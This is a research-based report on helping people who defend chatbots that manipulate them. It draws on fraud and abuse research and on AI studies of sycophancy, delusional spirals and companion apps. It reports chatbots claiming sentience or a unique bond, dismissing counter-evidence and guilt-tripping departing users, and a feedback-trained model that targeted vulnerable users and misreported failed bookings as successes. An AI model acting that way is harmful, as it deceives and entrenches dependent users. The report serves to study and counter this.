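# Intervening when users defend an AI system that is manipulating them

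## What the problem is and who can act on it

Some people who spend many hours talking to a chatbot come to depend on it in ways that damage their judgement, their finances or their closest relationships. Some of them defend the chatbot and turn away anyone who tries to help. Journalists began to document such cases widely in 2025. Relatives, clinicians, banks, police and AI companies now have to decide how to respond. Most of what they can draw on is experience with older problems that look similar: fraud, addiction, abusive partnerships, psychosis and high-control groups (cults and organisations that work like them).

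One marriage shows why intervening is hard. In 2025 a man using the pseudonym "Dex" noticed that his wife was behaving erratically and was speaking and writing in what seemed like a foreign language. He then discovered she had been communicating with what she believed were spiritual beings inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He told the journalist Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that he had no idea why he was "suddenly kicked to the curb". The couple, who had been together for more than a decade and had two young children, were divorcing, and Dex was still looking for "the thing that will pierce it".

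Dex co-founded a peer support group, partly in the hope that other members' experience would show him a way back to his wife. By the time of NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he had stopped looking for one. He now uses the group to help strangers. The hardest thing for him to hear there was that people feel important and intimately heard when they talk to chatbots. He asked whether that meant he had not been providing this himself.

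Neither article gives his wife's side, so we can only guess what she made of his efforts from how she treated him. Other users have explained themselves. The New York Times' *They asked an A.I. chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) describes Allyson, who came to see an entity called Kael, and not her husband, as her true partner. James, a man in upstate New York, told NPR that he had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret because the company could shut the chatbot down. To someone who believes a chatbot needs to be freed, a relative who wants the account deleted is asking for something close to a killing, and pleading more urgently makes the relative look more dangerous.

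### The basic terms

Dex's wife is an *affected user*, someone the system is manipulating, who may deny it. Dex is a *concerned person*, a relative, partner or friend who wants to help.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by exploiting a person's needs or weaknesses instead of informing their judgement, whether or not anyone intends it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the listener can scrutinise, and from coercion, which takes options away by force. The paper treats deception, the deliberate planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

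People call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses these examples to challenge some philosophers' view that manipulation must be hidden. So a user who says she knows exactly what her chatbot is doing may be right about that and still be under its influence.

An *AI companion* is a chatbot built or used for a continuing emotional relationship, including general-purpose products that people use this way. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by sending messages or making payments, so harm can happen without the user doing anything further.

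*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the cost of accuracy. A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, described one to NPR. He asked ChatGPT about pi, and the conversation grew until the chatbot told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not finished high school, the chatbot presented this as an advantage, saying it gave him "a unique perspective". He later warned government authorities about a cybersecurity threat that did not exist.

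*Insight*, in psychiatry, is a person's awareness that their beliefs or behaviour may be part of a problem. People can know how they sound to others and still not recognise that they may be ill. Allyson told The New York Times that she knew she sounded like a "nut job", then pointed to her degrees in psychology and social work as proof that she would recognise mental illness. People who lack insight into their own case can also misjudge other people's. Brooks, who has recovered, told Harrison Dupré that users still in their own spirals write to assure him that he was never delusional and had been onto something.

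### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Many writers would reject the clause "whether or not anyone intends it". Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing someone's capacity to reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite an influential definition by Daniel Susser and coauthors that also requires intent. They give the main argument for this requirement, which is that a definition without intent would include too much. For example, a system trying out actions during training might happen on a covert, harmful one but not make a habit of it, which looks like an accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also keeps intent, to separate chance effects from a systematic pattern.

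Both works define a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require attributing a mind to the system, but Carroll and colleagues concede that researchers have no agreed way to measure even this minimal kind of intent.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a counterexample to the view that bypassing someone's reasoning is enough to count as manipulation. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who resembles the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong craving. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but clearly hasn't manipulated him. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that the behaviour must be there partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, but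 a recommendation algorithm does if it keeps serving inflammatory videos because they keep people watching, even if its engineer never foresaw the result.

This condition largely serves the purpose that intent was meant to serve, and the word "exploiting" in the working definition refers to it. The one-off accident in training also fails the condition. It is less clear whether the condition is met when a model produces a guilt trip only because its training text was full of them. Perhaps the guilt trips are in the text because they work on people, but that is a stretch. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, the philosophers who developed the view, present it as a change to the ordinary concept and favour it only tentatively.

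The practical argument seems stronger than the philosophical one. Dex had no way to find out what anyone at OpenAI intended, and knowing would not have helped him work out how to talk to his wife. Intent matters more for blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that lawyers can attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects, but that the system has no guilty mind and so will generally not meet criminal law's test.

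One risk of a wide definition is inferring manipulation merely because someone has chosen differently from what we think best, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against. A daughter's embarrassment at her mother's attachment to a chatbot, for example, is not evidence of how the chatbot influences her mother. Akbulut and colleagues also think that manipulation always involves harm in the process but may not lead to a harmful outcome. An outsider therefore has to establish both the manipulative influence and the harmful outcome before overriding anyone's wishes.

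### Three sources of manipulation

The first is a product designed to hold attention. In Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, a psychologist said that developers design commercial models to keep users on the platform, and that engagement is a different goal from patient care. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave, which is when such a design would be visible. The researchers had a language model play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion app, and then say goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including those that tempted the user with a reward for staying and those that implied leaving would hurt the chatbot.

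Replies like these show what an app does, but not whether anyone at the company asked for it. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that when Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it told him its top priority was keeping the user engaged. That explanation is not reliable evidence, because ChatGPT had also told him, falsely, that his mathematics could break encryption.

Training a model on user approval can also produce unintended manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the model began to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In a booking task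 where users could not see the model's actions, it reported failed bookings as successful.

When the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible to manipulation, the model identified and manipulated those users, based on hints in their background that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. The researchers acknowledge that the users were simulated and some of the set-ups were unrealistic, so the experiment shows a pressure toward manipulation but doesn't establish that any product manipulates its users. It does suggest why a relative who tries the same chatbot for an evening may find nothing wrong with it.

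A real case came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal, according to the company's statement in Futurism. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update may not explain all the spirals of that spring, since Brooks's began in May, after the withdrawal had started.

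The third source is a person, such as a fraudster, who uses AI to manipulate someone else. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. In one condition they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The model did so, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. But these were short chats with paid volunteers, and the measure of success also counted people persuaded by honest arguments. More manipulative tactics did not reliably lead to more success. The study therefore shows that a fraudster can get manipulative text on request, but it is much weaker evidence of how well that text works over months on a lonely person.

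The sources of manipulation can overlap, since a fraudster can work through a companion app that also rewards long sessions. Distinguishing them still helps a family decide whom to approach. A developer can retrain a model that flatters too much, but a fraudster will switch to another model, so in cases of fraud the bank is a better place to start.

### Who can act

Five groups have some power over these situations, and each sees a different part of them. Here, a *platform* is the company that runs the app or service, and a *developer* is the company that trains the model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT.

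| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned persons | Changes in sleep, speech, spending and friendships; the chats, if the user shares them | How they treat the user; whether to call in anyone else |
| Clinicians | Symptoms, and what the patient chooses to tell them | Treatment; in an emergency, and within the law, admission without consent |
| Banks and authorities | Payments and payees; reports of danger | Delaying or blocking payments; welfare checks and court orders |
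| Platforms | Conversations, hours of use, account history | Warnings, limits, referrals, suspension |
| Developers | Training signals, test results, patterns across many users | How the model behaves for everyone; whether it stays available |

The people who care most about a user usually see the least of the problem. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply involved he was. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man who read thousands of pages of a friend's ChatGPT conversations, but only because he had offered to check some code and the friend sent them. Clinicians are better placed to notice than one might expect. In a 2026 American Psychological Association survey, 36% of psychologists said that patients were developing a dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. But they see this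 in people who have already sought help, and there is no report that Dex's wife had.

An intervention can address one part of the problem and leave the rest unchanged. Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian entrepreneur, watched his uncle build a companion called AlisS and cut off most of the family. Brisson's mother called the police, who placed the uncle in a psychiatric hospital, where he kept talking to AlisS. The Hustle reports that the chatbot wrote, "I will never leave you." The family and the police had used their strongest powers without stopping the conversation. OpenAI could have changed how the chatbot responded, but it knew nothing about the family.

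### The order of steps

Helpers do better if they first understand why people protect those who exploit them, and how an AI system wins the same loyalty. The steps that follow start roughly with those that need the user's cooperation and end with those that don't, because a forced step can make the user break off contact with a relative, and the gentler steps depend on that contact. The order changes in an emergency. If the user's savings are about to be transferred tonight, for example, the fourth step comes first.

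1. Decide whether the system is manipulating the user, and whether the harm justifies stepping in.
2. Keep contact, and get the person to accept some help.
3. Try to change what the person believes about the system.
4. Limit money, access or an agent's powers, against the user's wishes if necessary.
5. Get the platform or developer to change what the system says.
6. Find affected users whom nobody has noticed, and bring in other people around them.
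7. Remove or replace the system, knowing that its users will defend it.
8. Check whether any of this worked.

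## Understanding why people protect those who exploit them

People defended those who exploited them long before chatbots, and researchers have studied why in romance fraud, abusive partnerships and high-control groups. In all three, relatives worry about *entrenchment*, when outside criticism no longer loosens a person's commitment and may strengthen it. In romance fraud, a criminal courts someone online under an invented identity to get their money. This is the closest of the three to a relationship with an AI companion, because most of it consists of messages on a screen and the partner doesn't exist.

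### How the commitment builds

*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies into one account of how romance frauds proceed. They begin with idealised attention. Fraudsters fit the invented persona to whatever the target reveals, write at regular times, talk about a shared future and sometimes propose marriage. Some also "love bomb" the target, declaring affection so intensely over a short period that the target has little time to make sober decisions about money.

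People may get something valuable from a relationship with someone who exploits them. In *The Online dating romance scam*, Whitty and Buchanan (2015) interviewed 14 women and six men, aged 38 to 71, who had fallen for a scammer posing as a romantic partner. They described an ideal partner they could tell anything without fear of judgement. One man, Harvey, called the relationship therapeutic because someone saw him differently from what he had been hearing about himself.

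The fraudster then moves the conversation from the dating site to private messages, where moderators can't see it, and may ask the target to keep the relationship secret from family and friends, usually on the pretext that outsiders would judge it. This also prepares the target for a relative's objections, because the partner has already predicted them. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire showed that people hold on to a belief better if they have already heard a weak argument against it and seen that argument refuted. McGuire worked with uncontroversial beliefs, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, so applying his finding to a love affair is a guess, though a reasonable one.

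Requests for money often start small, perhaps for a phone or a passport, and grow. The fraudster almost always promises to pay the money back, so a victim who admits the truth also gives up hope of repayment. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, suggested that near-wins help to keep victims in the scam. Like a gambler who has just missed a jackpot, the victim believes the meeting or the payout is one more transfer away. Three of the women whom Whitty and Buchanan interviewed flew to Ghana to collect large sums they believed were theirs, and armed men held them for several days.

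If the victim begins to have doubts, the fraudster often becomes affectionate again, or uses guilt, silence or threats of self-harm, which make the victim afraid of losing that affection.

Shame then makes it harder to get out. One woman in Whitty and Buchanan's study ended a close friendship because the friend believed her relationship was a scam. When she learned the friend had been right, she was too ashamed to tell her and went without support she badly wanted. Another, Betty, hid her losses from her children because she expected them to be angry about their inheritance. When she eventually told them part of the story, they stopped speaking to her.

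Researchers know more about what fraudsters do than about how it affects victims psychologically. Police reports and message logs document the tactics, but most evidence about the psychological effects comes from victims' later accounts, and knowing how the fraud ended may colour what they remember. This research is also sparse. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies* (2023), a systematic review, covers only 26 empirical studies from 2000 to 2021, half of them qualitative.

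High-control groups can draw people in in a similar way. The term "love bombing" goes back to the Unification Church, whose members showered newcomers with attention in the 1970s. Those who stay in such groups tend to spend more and more time with fellow members, hear that worried relatives are hostile or misled, and give up work, savings or friendships, which leaves them less to go back to. But most people don't stay. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the church's workshops in the London area in 1979. Around 90% had no further involvement, and fewer than 4% were members two years later. These techniques don't work on everyone, and those who become entrenched probably had a need that the group met.

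### When victims know the truth and still feel attached

Most of the people Whitty and Buchanan interviewed found it extremely hard to separate the criminal from the invented partner, even after hearing that the suspect was of a different race or sex. One of them, Lucy, could not picture a criminal writing the messages she had received, and wondered whether a real man had started writing to her before someone else took over his account.

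Rose accepted that it was a scam but still pictured the man in the photographs writing the emails. She tracked down the man whose pictures the criminals had stolen and sent him romantic emails, though he wasn't interested. Her sister could not understand how Rose could have such feelings for someone she knew wasn't real.

Vera's case is the most worrying. The Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British law enforcement body, had told her about the fraud and asked her to stop talking to the man. He had also confessed and said he loved her. She first told the interviewer she was staying in touch to get her money back, then that she wanted to catch him. Finally she said, crying, that she cared about him and would be "all alone again". In later interviews she was planning to send him more money.

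Many victims were more upset about losing the relationship than losing the money, however large the sum. Two said they would pay to continue the relationship, although they knew it was false. It's unclear how common this is. Whitty and Buchanan write "most" in their abstract and "some" in their results, and they warn against counting in so small a sample. They found their participants through the police and an earlier survey, and people who had recovered quickly may have been less willing to do a three-to-five-hour interview.

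Whitty and Buchanan class both disbelief in the scam and the failure to separate the two identities as denial, and they think denial leaves people open to a second fraud. But the two forms call for different responses. More proof might have helped someone who thought the police had the wrong person, but it would have done little for Rose, who did not dispute the facts.

*Romance Scams* (Chuang, 2021) suggests that victims like Rose may have pictured the partner so vividly and for so long that the image persists after they learn the truth. Chuang concedes there is no empirical evidence for this yet.

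Victims of fraud can stay loyal to the fraudsters after the fraud is exposed, even without a romantic attachment. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* (Bar Lev, Maha and Topliceanu, 2022) discusses interviews with 31 victims of investment fraud. Some of them distrusted banks and thought the fraudsters more trustworthy. When the government closed the scheme, they blamed the government for the collapse and assumed the scheme would otherwise have kept paying. The intervention had given them a way to explain the loss without blaming the fraudsters.

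### Why people stay with someone who hurts them

In 1981, the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed *traumatic bonding* to explain why women stay attached to violent partners. They thought such a bond forms when one partner has much more power than the other and the abuse is intermittent, with affection and apologies in between. Deception doesn't explain much of this attachment, because the harm is often plain to the victim.

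The weaker partner comes to think less of herself and feel she needs the stronger one. After an assault she is frightened and exhausted, and her attacker is the one who comforts her. Because his kindness is unpredictable, she keeps hoping for it through long bad stretches, much as laboratory animals keep pressing a lever for longer if it has only sometimes produced food. Dutton and Painter compared the bond to an elastic band that pulls her back once she has left and her fear fades.

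Donald Dutton and Susan Painter tested their theory of traumatic bonding in 1993 with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months after the first assessment, the women's attachment to those partners had fallen by only about 27%. The amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and the imbalance of power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point.

This is real support, but it comes from women describing a relationship that had ended, so it leaves out women who never left. It also doesn't show that unpredictable kindness caused the attachment, since a woman who still loves her former partner may remember more of the good days.

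The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's *investment model* does without trauma. It treats commitment as a sum:

commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives

Investments are what a person would lose by leaving, such as years, money or shared friends. Alternatives include other partners and a tolerable life alone. A woman can therefore be very unhappy and still committed if she has invested a lot and has nowhere to go. In 1995, Rusbult and Martz applied the model to 100 women at a shelter. Women with poorer alternatives and heavier investments felt more committed to their partners, and the more committed women were more likely to go back.

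The investment model has the strongest statistical support of any theory here. In 2003 Benjamin Le and Christopher Agnew pooled 52 studies with more than 11,000 participants, and the model's three terms accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation in commitment. Most of those participants were in ordinary relationships, and we can't tell what came first from a questionnaire that measures everything at once. Still, the model helps explain Vera's behaviour. Her fear of being alone was a judgement about her alternatives, and the police could not change that by proving the fraud. Some treatments for families address this by making life outside the harmful attachment more rewarding.

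Evan Stark, a sociologist and forensic social worker, argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that asking why a woman wants to stay, as both theories do, can be the wrong question. She may stay with an abuser and defend him because leaving or complaining is dangerous. He may cut her off from her friends, take charge of her money, set rules for how she dresses or keeps house, and enforce those rules with threats and frequent low-level violence.

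Stark developed this account from decades of casework, including with women whose cases went to court. It's persuasive as a description, and England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in 2015. But casework can't show how often control, rather than attachment, explains why a victim defends her abuser.

Fraudsters can do some of this from a distance. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe scammers who demand constant availability and make victims account for the time they spend offline. If a partner like that can read a woman's messages, her brother may learn very little about how she feels when she writes to him that all is well.

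### Whether people believe harder after being proved wrong

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own actions. Leon Festinger, the American psychologist who proposed the theory in 1957, thought people relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Someone who has sent her savings to a stranger can't undo the payments, so she may relieve the discomfort by continuing to believe in him.

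In the classic test, published in 1959, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull manual tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks more highly than students who received $20. The $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 was not, so the students who received $1 seem to have persuaded themselves that they hadn't quite lied.

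An international team has since repeated a related experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, asking students to write essays in favour of a rise in tuition fees, which they opposed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, writing the essay shifted attitudes, but students who had a choice about writing it shifted no more than students who had none. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that those with a choice would shift more, because people under orders can blame the orders. So people probably do justify what they have done, but psychologists are now less sure when they do it.

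*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, makes the more dramatic claim that people hold a belief more strongly after events refute it. The three men and their paid observers had joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed aliens had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Neither the flood nor the promised flying saucers came. In the book's account, the members decided their goodness had averted the flood, and began to seek converts after months of avoiding them.

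Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, drew on newly unsealed Festinger papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false. The group had been recruiting all along. In August 1954, Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, sent out an announcement. According to the book, no editor printed it, but Kelly found it in a magazine from that September. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

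Kelly's findings about the night itself are more damaging. Members regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry", and he encouraged this. When no saucers arrived, he mocked Martin's first attempted explanation and left the house. Laughead followed, and Riecken told him he was struggling with his own faith and asked for help. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings, replied, "I've cut every bridge", and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory. He went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message explaining why the flood had not come only after this announcement.

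Laughead may well have been sincere, and he clearly describes how it feels to be heavily invested. But he was reassuring a man he thought important, so the speech isn't evidence of what the group would have done if nobody had been studying it. Researchers who looked for the effect elsewhere generally did not find it. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and sometimes reduced it.

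Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks Kelly's focus on recruiting is too narrow. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general. Martin later channeled messages under the name Sister Thedra and suggested that the promised ascent might have been spiritual. Kelly counts only continued belief in the specific prophecy.

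Both can be right, and a family waiting for a prediction to fail should probably plan for both. The person may stop believing the prediction but still trust its source.

### Whether opposition strengthens the attachment

Relatives often hear that criticising a partner will only drive the couple closer together. Many people believe this. Brooks, Reysen and Katzarska-Miller found that people tend to assume stigmatised couples love each other more.

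The belief draws on the theory of *reactance*, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. Reactance is the urge to hold on to a freedom because someone threatens to remove it. In one early experiment, students rated several records and expected to choose one to keep. They tended to find a record more attractive after learning that it was no longer available. The theory predicts a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more and the threat is more serious, and none if the person never believed they had the choice. Later experiments have often found that forceful, controlling messages provoke anger and counterarguments. The evidence for reactance is good, but it mostly concerns short-term responses, and findings about losing a record may not apply to losing a partner.

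Richard Driscoll, Keith Davis and Milton Lipetz seemed to have found the same thing in romantic relationships. In 1972 they reported on 140 couples, 91 married and 49 dating, whom they had questioned twice, six to ten months apart. Increases in parental interference went with increases in love, a pattern they called the Romeo and Juliet effect.

In *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect*, Sinclair, Hood and Wright (2014) asked 396 people the original questions and some newer ones, twice over three to four months. Increases in parental interference were not associated with increases in love or commitment. People who reported more interference generally reported less love, commitment and trust. The study did replicate a lesser-known finding from 1972 that, among dating couples, trust fell and criticism of the partner grew as interference increased.

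Sinclair and colleagues also pooled 22 studies, including their own. Approval from family and friends was associated with more love (effect size 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.72) and more commitment (0.62, 0.50 to 0.74). These effects are measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of about 0.5 moderate.

Some evidence points the other way. The sociologist Diane Felmlee argued in UC Davis' *Parents and Friends Have Opposite Effects on Young Lovers* that students resist parental control by falling more deeply in love with the partner their family rejects. But according to Sinclair and colleagues' summary of the study, parental disapproval made a break-up less likely only when friends approved.

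In-Mind's *Does parental disapproval lead to love or dissolution* describes later work by Sinclair that also suggests allies matter. Relationships suffered only when both family and friends disapproved. People who wanted to make their own decisions withstood disapproval best, but wanting to defy their parents did not protect them in the same way. A worried parent therefore has some reason to find out who is encouraging the relationship before arguing against it.

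These findings apply only partly to exploitative relationships. Friends may disapprove because the partner treats their friend badly, in which case the bad treatment could explain both the disapproval and the weaker love. Sinclair and colleagues also accepted only participants whose friends and parents already knew about the relationship, which excludes the secret relationships that romance fraudsters try to create.

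There is decent evidence that criticism can fail to weaken an attachment, but much less that it makes people love an exploiter more. Criticism is more likely to make the person hide the relationship or drop the critic. Whitty and Buchanan report that one woman dropped a friend who had recognised the scam and warned her, but not that the warning made her love the man more.

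## Understanding how an AI system wins the same loyalty

A chatbot can offer much of what keeps people loyal to fraudsters and abusive partners. It gives close attention and reassurance, tells users they are special, and sometimes appeals to their pity. Researchers can observe this more directly than fraud, because they can read the logs or try the app themselves. They know much less about how months of such messages affect a person.

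### Constant attention and agreement

A romance fraudster has to sleep and may be writing to other victims, but a chatbot answers at any hour. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) compares AI companions with people, pets, celebrities and objects on seven features that he thinks strengthen attachment. People fall short on two because they aren't always available and sometimes judge. AI companions have all seven, at least to some degree.

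The comparison is De Freitas's own classification, but he also cites surveys. Regular users of Replika, a popular companion app, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. Replika's users were presumably already looking for companionship, so the gap may reflect who chooses the app as much as its effect on them.

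The comfort seems to be real. In experiments that De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube, mainly because people felt heard. But the benefit didn't build over a week of daily chats. In another study, texting every day with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. A worried relative may be competing with something that helps every evening, but only temporarily.

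Chatbots also tend to take the user's side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better or worse.

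The same team then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the rest talked to one instructed to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship.

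Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. These differences are modest, though they came from a single conversation. The bigger problem is that the other chatbot was instructed to find fault, and most people prefer flattery to harsh criticism. The live experiment didn't test whether participants would also prefer flattery to advice that weighed both sides.

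Some other results are more worrying for families. Participants called the agreeable chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In a separate experiment, 801 people read a reply to an imagined dispute. The reply swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a person had, so saying "it's only a computer" may not persuade someone. Cheng and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's view. If a husband wants his wife to spend less time with the chatbot, she may hear very little of his side from it.

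*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can end up in a delusional spiral.

### What chatbots wrote to 19 harmed users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what chatbots write during a spiral. It uses the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages.

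There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They first read samples and drew up 28 codes, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient", each with a description and examples. Gemini then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A code was counted as present in a message if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes.

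To check Gemini's work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini's agreement with the human majority was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human coders agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a similar scale. Gemini tended to flag too many messages, and the human coders rejected more than a third of those it flagged. The figures for some codes are therefore much more reliable than those for others.

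**Claims of feeling or consciousness.** For the average user, 21.2% of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient. This is one of the more reliable figures, since Gemini and the human majority agreed on 19 of the 20 messages they both labelled for this code. But the code is broad, covering "I love you" as well as outright claims to be conscious. All 19 users wrote to the chatbot as if it had feelings or a mind.

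Users and chatbots seem to encourage each other in this. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience within the next three messages were 3.9 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would express romantic interest were 7.4 times the usual.

Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They continued for more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. These correlations don't show that romance keeps people talking, because the calculation accounted for how far into a conversation each message came but not for which user was writing. A few romantic users who always talked for hours could produce the same result.

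**Claims of a unique bond.** The chatbot contrasted itself with other people in about 8% of its messages, for example by promising to keep telling the user the truth "even if no one else listens". Of the 19 logs, 17 contained at least five such messages. Fraudsters and high-control groups also set themselves apart from everyone else in a person's life, usually on purpose, but a chatbot may do it only because the user has just complained that nobody listens.

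**Dismissing counter-evidence.** Gemini flagged 2.7% of chatbot messages for explaining away evidence, but this figure is nearly useless because the researchers checked a sample of 20 messages for this code and confirmed no examples. One log does clearly show a chatbot doing it. The user brought the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew, which contradicted what it had been telling them about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others "have worked very hard to suppress". If a relative joins that conversation with another article, the user is likely to see them as part of the cover-up.

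The 19 users are not typical of people who use chatbots. They volunteered, some with help from Etienne Brisson and Allan Brooks, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. So the study describes some bad cases, but it can't show how common they are or which messages caused the harm.

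### When users try to leave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the study of how apps reply to a goodbye, covered 200 farewells on each of six of the most popular apps. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of them, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the share to 31%.

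The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The second most common was to imply that the chatbot would suffer if the user left. The apps did this after only four exchanges, so they weren't responding to a long relationship.

Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave. The differences among the other five apps are harder to interpret, because on some of them the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy reply may come from a character whose creator wanted it to be clingy.

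To test whether these replies work, the researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
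| Hints at something more to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Tries to restrain the user physically | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. The abstract's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is accurate, but the baseline was close to zero, so people still spent little extra time with Jessie.

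Curiosity largely explained why people stayed after the hint that Jessie had one more thing to tell them. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the pushier replies, often to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment didn't explain either effect. These explanations rely on how participants rated their own feelings afterwards, so they are less certain than the finding that people stayed.

Many were just being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were courteous about it. When Jessie asked one of them, "Don't I matter to you at all?", the participant answered, "You have been more than enough." If paid participants feel obliged to be polite to a chatbot after fifteen minutes, someone who has talked to one every day for a year probably feels a stronger obligation.

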